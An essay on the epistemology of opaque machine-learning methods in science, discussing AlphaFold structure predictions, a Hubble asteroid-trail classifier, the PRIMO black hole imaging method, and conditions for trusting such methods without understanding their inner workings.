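Predicted structures have a better record in drug discovery than these results suggest. The Mac1 study cites earlier findings that ligands fitted into AlphaFold2's structures were placed less accurately than ligands fitted into measured ones. But when researchers searched for new ligands with each kind of structure, they found similar numbers of ligands, and the ligands were of similar quality. A wrong detail in the predicted structure may matter little if a chemist then tests each candidate in the laboratory.

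### Whether the reliance is blind

Koskinen's standard allows a scientist to use an instrument she cannot explain as long as somebody else understands it and can answer for it. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, so Koskinen calls reliance on it "blind".

A classifier adjusted to miss fewer cases raises more false alarms. Someone ought to be responsible for choosing the balance, but this is one of the things nobody can answer for. Koskinen also describes a printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers report a toaster in almost any scene. Testing exposed this weakness, but its cause is still not entirely clear.

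Her account of older instruments is oversimplified. She writes that someone in the community always knows how an instrument works, but this was not true of the coherer in early radio receivers. She could reply that researchers could investigate how the coherer worked, whereas people can never follow all the steps of a large network. This difference is real, but an operator in 1900 still had to judge his receiver by whether the messages came through.

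Jakob Ortmann's *Of opaque oracles* (2025) uses AlphaFold2 to answer her. He argues that relying on an opaque system requires the system to be reliable, and doesn't require trust in someone who understands it. Trust still matters, because users need to know that trustworthy researchers have tested the system and established its reliability for the users' purpose. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024) also holds that science depends on trust between people, but denies that this trust requires full transparency.

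Ortmann's answer works for the proteins that CASP and the crystallographers tested. Named assessors with established reputations can report how often the predictions were right, and a biologist who uses one is in no worse a position than a chemist using a calibrated meter. Before 2025, nobody had established how reliable the predictions were for redesigned binding sites, and the first published results were bad. Ortmann's phrase "for a given context" is therefore an important qualification. A user who does not know which changes to the input matter cannot always tell whether her protein belongs to the tested context, so some of the blindness Koskinen describes remains.

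Zakharova asks whether the predictions amount to knowledge. She sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An unconfirmed prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a principle that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be completely inaccessible to people.

She gives up the third. She defends the second by imagining a guru with an excellent record of predicting discoveries that will win Nobel Prizes. Nobody would count the guru's next prediction as knowledge, so a good record is not enough. She concludes that AlphaFold must contain a principle of protein folding, and that science can know this principle even though no scientist does. She borrows from the philosopher Alexander Bird the idea that knowledge belongs to science as a social system. A result counts as this kind of knowledge if it can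 be stated as a claim, if the system can filter out errors, and if other research can build on it.

The argument depends on AlphaFold containing such a principle. Zakharova grants this for the sake of argument and leaves open whether the network relies on shortcuts instead. The glycine test is evidence against the assumption, at least for AlphaFold3 and binding, because if the principle covered the forces between protein and ligand, the predictions should have changed when the charges disappeared. The crystallographers' success with a new fold is evidence for it. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel also lend it some support in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (2024), where they argue that if the success of scientific theories is best explained by their being roughly true, then AlphaFold2's success suggests that it accurately represents something about proteins. But similarity to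 the training examples could also explain that success, and this explanation is harder to dismiss the more closely a protein resembles one already in the archive.

Zakharova also denies that there is any useful status between knowledge and no knowledge, because in practice scientists treat predicted and measured structures alike. Terwilliger's team give a reason to treat them differently. Anyone can check a doubtful loop in a measured structure against its diffraction data, but a prediction has no such data. Song (2026) argues that AlphaFold's reliability lies in its connections with other scientific products and communities, not in correspondence with proteins alone. Those connections do expose errors, as the maps and the altered binding sites show, but only one protein at a time, and most of the 200 million predictions have no such connections.

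### Asteroid trails in the Hubble archive

While the Hubble Space Telescope takes a long exposure of a distant galaxy, an asteroid sometimes crosses the view and leaves a trail. The trail is usually curved because Hubble orbits the Earth during the exposure. Searching the archive for these trails by eye is slow because very few pictures contain one. In *Hubble Asteroid Hunter*, Kruk, García Martín and colleagues (2022) gave most of this work first to the public and then to a neural network.

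The team cut the pictures into quarters and put them on a website, where 11,482 volunteers took part and ten examined each quarter. A quarter counted as containing a trail if more than half of its viewers said so, which gave 1,488 trails, in about 1 per cent of the quarters. The team used these to train a classifier with Google's AutoML, a service that also chooses the network's design. The training data included objects that people can mistake for asteroids, such as satellites, cosmic rays and the curved images of distant galaxies.

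The team then ran the classifier on the whole archive up to March 2021, including about 16,000 quarters that no volunteer had seen. Doboszewski and Elder report that this yielded 2,487 new trails, of which the scientists confirmed 1,701 (68 per cent) by further analysis. Kruk and colleagues credit the 1,701 to the volunteers and the classifier together, so the figure does not show how many the classifier would have found alone.

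The team then compared the confirmed trails with the positions of known asteroids, calculated from their orbits, and matched 670 trails to 454 known objects. The other 1,031 trails were on average 1.6 magnitudes fainter than the matched ones, or less than a quarter as bright. This fits the team's view that they are mostly from undiscovered asteroids, because surveys from the ground miss faint ones.

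In this case an astronomer can accept a particular trail without knowing how the classifier works, by looking at the picture and judging whether Hubble's motion would produce that curve. Koskinen cites Ronald Giere's description of Hubble as a system in which somebody is responsible for every part. No one can take that responsibility for the classifier's internal workings, but the people who confirmed the trails can answer for each trail.

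Checking the classifier's detections does not reveal the trails it missed. The vote among volunteers may have made such misses more likely. If each volunteer has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a bright trail, at least six of ten will notice it 97 per cent of the time. For a faint trail that each has a 40 per cent chance of noticing, this falls to 17 per cent. The training examples would then include few faint trails, although faint asteroids are the ones astronomers know least about.

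Missing faint trails does not affect the trails already confirmed, but it lowers any count. Kruk and colleagues estimate about 80 asteroids per square degree near the plane of the planets' orbits, and missed trails make such a figure too low. Astronomers can measure the loss by adding artificial trails of known brightness to the pictures and counting how many the classifier finds. Weber's critics tested their bars in a similar way, by feeding known pulses into them.

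### Filling the gaps in a picture of a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope is a network of radio dishes. Each pair of dishes measures how strongly one pattern of stripes is present in the source, and pairs that are farther apart measure finer stripes. With enough pairs, astronomers could add up the stripes and recover the picture. The eight dishes used in 2017 form at most 28 pairs. The Earth's rotation lets each pair sample several patterns, but most patterns remain unmeasured.

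A strip of four patches, with brightnesses a, b, c and d, shows why this leaves many pictures possible. Suppose the array measures only the total brightness and one pattern of stripes:

a + b + c + d = 4 and a − b + c − d = 2.

It follows only that a + c = 3 and b + d = 1. The strips (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5), (2, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5, 2, 0.5) all fit perfectly. An astronomer has to add an assumption to choose between them.

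The methods used to make the black hole images published in 2019 and 2022 rely on general assumptions, for instance that brightness is never negative and that the picture is fairly smooth. The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration applied several methods with many settings and trusted only the features that appeared consistently. The ring did, but the positions of bright spots on it varied, and the astronomers treated them as artefacts. The work is slow. The first image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 came out two years after the observations, and an image from the 2018 data did not come out until 2024.

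PRIMO, a method developed by Lia Medeiros and colleagues, fills the gaps in the telescope's data with assumptions learned from simulations of hot gas falling into a black hole. Doboszewski and Elder report that it was trained on 30,720 simulated snapshots. The algorithm finds a set of basic patterns, called principal components, that combine to reproduce the snapshots, then looks for the combination that best fits the telescope's data. Fine detail is correlated with coarse shape in the simulations, so the resulting image contains detail that the array did not measure. The PRIMO image of M87's black hole, published in 2023 from the 2017 data, is about twice as sharp as the original.

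The four patches also show where this can go wrong. Suppose that every simulated strip is a mixture of two patterns, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, −1, 0, −1). The two measurements then fix the mixture as one part of the first and half a part of the second, which gives

(2, 0.5, 1, 0.5).

If the real strip is (1, 0.5, 2, 0.5), the array records the same data, and the method puts the brightest patch in the wrong place. The mistake comes from the simulations, in which the first patch is always brighter than the third. It occurs even though the learning has worked correctly and the fit is perfect.

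PRIMO does not use a deep neural network, and Doboszewski and Elder consider its learning method fairly transparent. They worry more about the simulations it learns from. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, the collaboration compared simulations with eleven constraints drawn from observations, and no simulation satisfied all eleven. Six passed at first but failed when the researchers ran them for longer. The collaboration could not tell whether the physics in the simulations was incomplete, one of the constraints was wrong, or the calculation was inaccurate. A method trained on these simulations inherits their faults, and studying the method would not reveal them.

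M87's black hole is an easier case because a clear class of simulations matches it. In tests, PRIMO also recovered images of simulated black holes with a different spin from those in its training set. In another test, researchers built the basic patterns from random blobs instead of simulated black holes, and the method still produced accurate images, although it needed more patterns. These results suggest that the data determine much of the picture at the array's normal resolution. They do not support the finer detail, so Medeiros and colleagues published a blurred version alongside the sharp one.

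### Four conditions for trusting an opaque method

From the Hubble and black hole cases, Doboszewski and Elder draw four conditions:

- C1: the training data are large and varied enough to include a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- C2: scientists keep track of the biases that the choices made in building the method may introduce.
- C3: scientists test the method in a domain they have already explored by other means before they draw conclusions from it.
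- C4: the results agree with those of independent methods or lines of evidence.

Conditions C1 and C2 always apply. Adding C3 is enough for familiar cases, such as repeated observations of the same black hole at the same resolution. Unfamiliar cases also require C4. If the conditions hold, Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to demand an explanation of the method's inner workings.

They do not discuss AlphaFold2, but the conditions apply to it too.

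| Condition | AlphaFold2 | Hubble classifier | PRIMO (M87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, varied training data | Many kinds of protein, but only measurable ones | Trails that most viewers noticed, plus look-alikes | Many snapshots, all from one family of simulations |
| C2, tracking bias | Outside groups compare predictions with new maps | Experts check detections; misses need a separate test | Tests with other spins and with random blobs |
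| C3, explored domain | Met for natural proteins like those measured | Met for trails that people can see | Met at normal resolution, not for the extra detail |
| C4, independent agreement | Available wherever a laboratory measures the protein | Expert inspection and known orbits | Hard to establish |

C4 is a problem for PRIMO because its training set contains earlier results. Its developers scaled the simulated black holes to a mass of 6.5 billion Suns, a value that came partly from the 2019 analysis of the same observations. If PRIMO's picture agrees with the 2019 picture, some of that agreement was built into the training set. The agreement therefore adds less confidence than an independent result would, as when a second microscope repeats the first one's errors.

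A failure in cosmology shows why C1 is hard to satisfy with simulations. Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a model on simulated galaxies, and it could estimate the density of matter in a universe to within about 10 per cent from a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. Both sets were serious attempts to describe the same physics, so the training examples, though numerous, did not cover a wide enough range.

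The conditions require knowledge of the problem instead of knowledge of the method's inner workings. Applying C3 requires deciding where the explored domain ends, which Doboszewski and Elder admit can be subtle. A redesigned enzyme that differs from a natural one by a few amino acids seems to fall within that domain until someone thinks of removing the binding site. A partial explanation of the network might have suggested that test sooner, by showing how heavily the network relies on related sequences. Explanations may therefore be more useful than they allow, at least for finding out where C3 stops applying.

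### Learned models inside the instrument

In *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, Hogg and Villar (2024) argue that scientists can use a model they do not understand for the parts of a project that they do not need to understand. Astronomers already measure infrared light with detectors made of mercury, cadmium and tellurium without knowing the solid-state physics in detail. Scientists must be able to test such parts of a project, and must test them, but do not have to explain them.

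This rules out some popular uses, such as training a network on a few well-measured objects, using it to estimate a property of millions of others, and then averaging the estimates. Suppose a network pulls every estimate a tenth of the way towards the training average of 80. For a group of stars whose true average is 50, the estimates will average 53. The extra 3 hardly matters for a single star with a random error of 10, but averaging over 10,000 stars reduces the random error to 0.1 and leaves the extra 3 unchanged. Hogg and Villar stress that this happens even when the new objects come from the same population as the training examples, so it is a different problem from failure on unfamiliar cases.

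They also warn against emulators, which are networks trained to imitate a slow simulation. If one team using an emulator gets the expected answer and another gets a surprising one, only the second is likely to find money to repeat the work with the full simulation. Errors that produce expected results therefore stay hidden, while those that produce surprises come to light.

Hogg and Villar recommend machine learning for calibration, among other uses. Every measurement includes effects of the instrument, which a scientist wants to remove rather than understand. Suppose an astronomer sees a star dim by 1 per cent and suspects that a planet has passed in front of it, but the detector's sensitivity also drifts. She can train a flexible model to predict the drift from other stars recorded at the same time. If even a very flexible model of the drift cannot reproduce the dimming, the planet becomes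 a more convincing explanation. Hogg and Villar therefore call the flexible model the conservative choice. They cite the calibration of images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a large map of the sky, as an early example.

The choice is conservative about whether the planet exists, but it can make the planet seem too small. A very flexible model may absorb part of the real dimming and reduce it from, say, 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Because the dimming is proportional to the area of the planet's disc, the astronomer would then underestimate its radius by 16 per cent (√0.7 ≈ 0.84). She can check how much the model absorbs by adding artificial dips of known depth to the data and measuring their depth after the correction.
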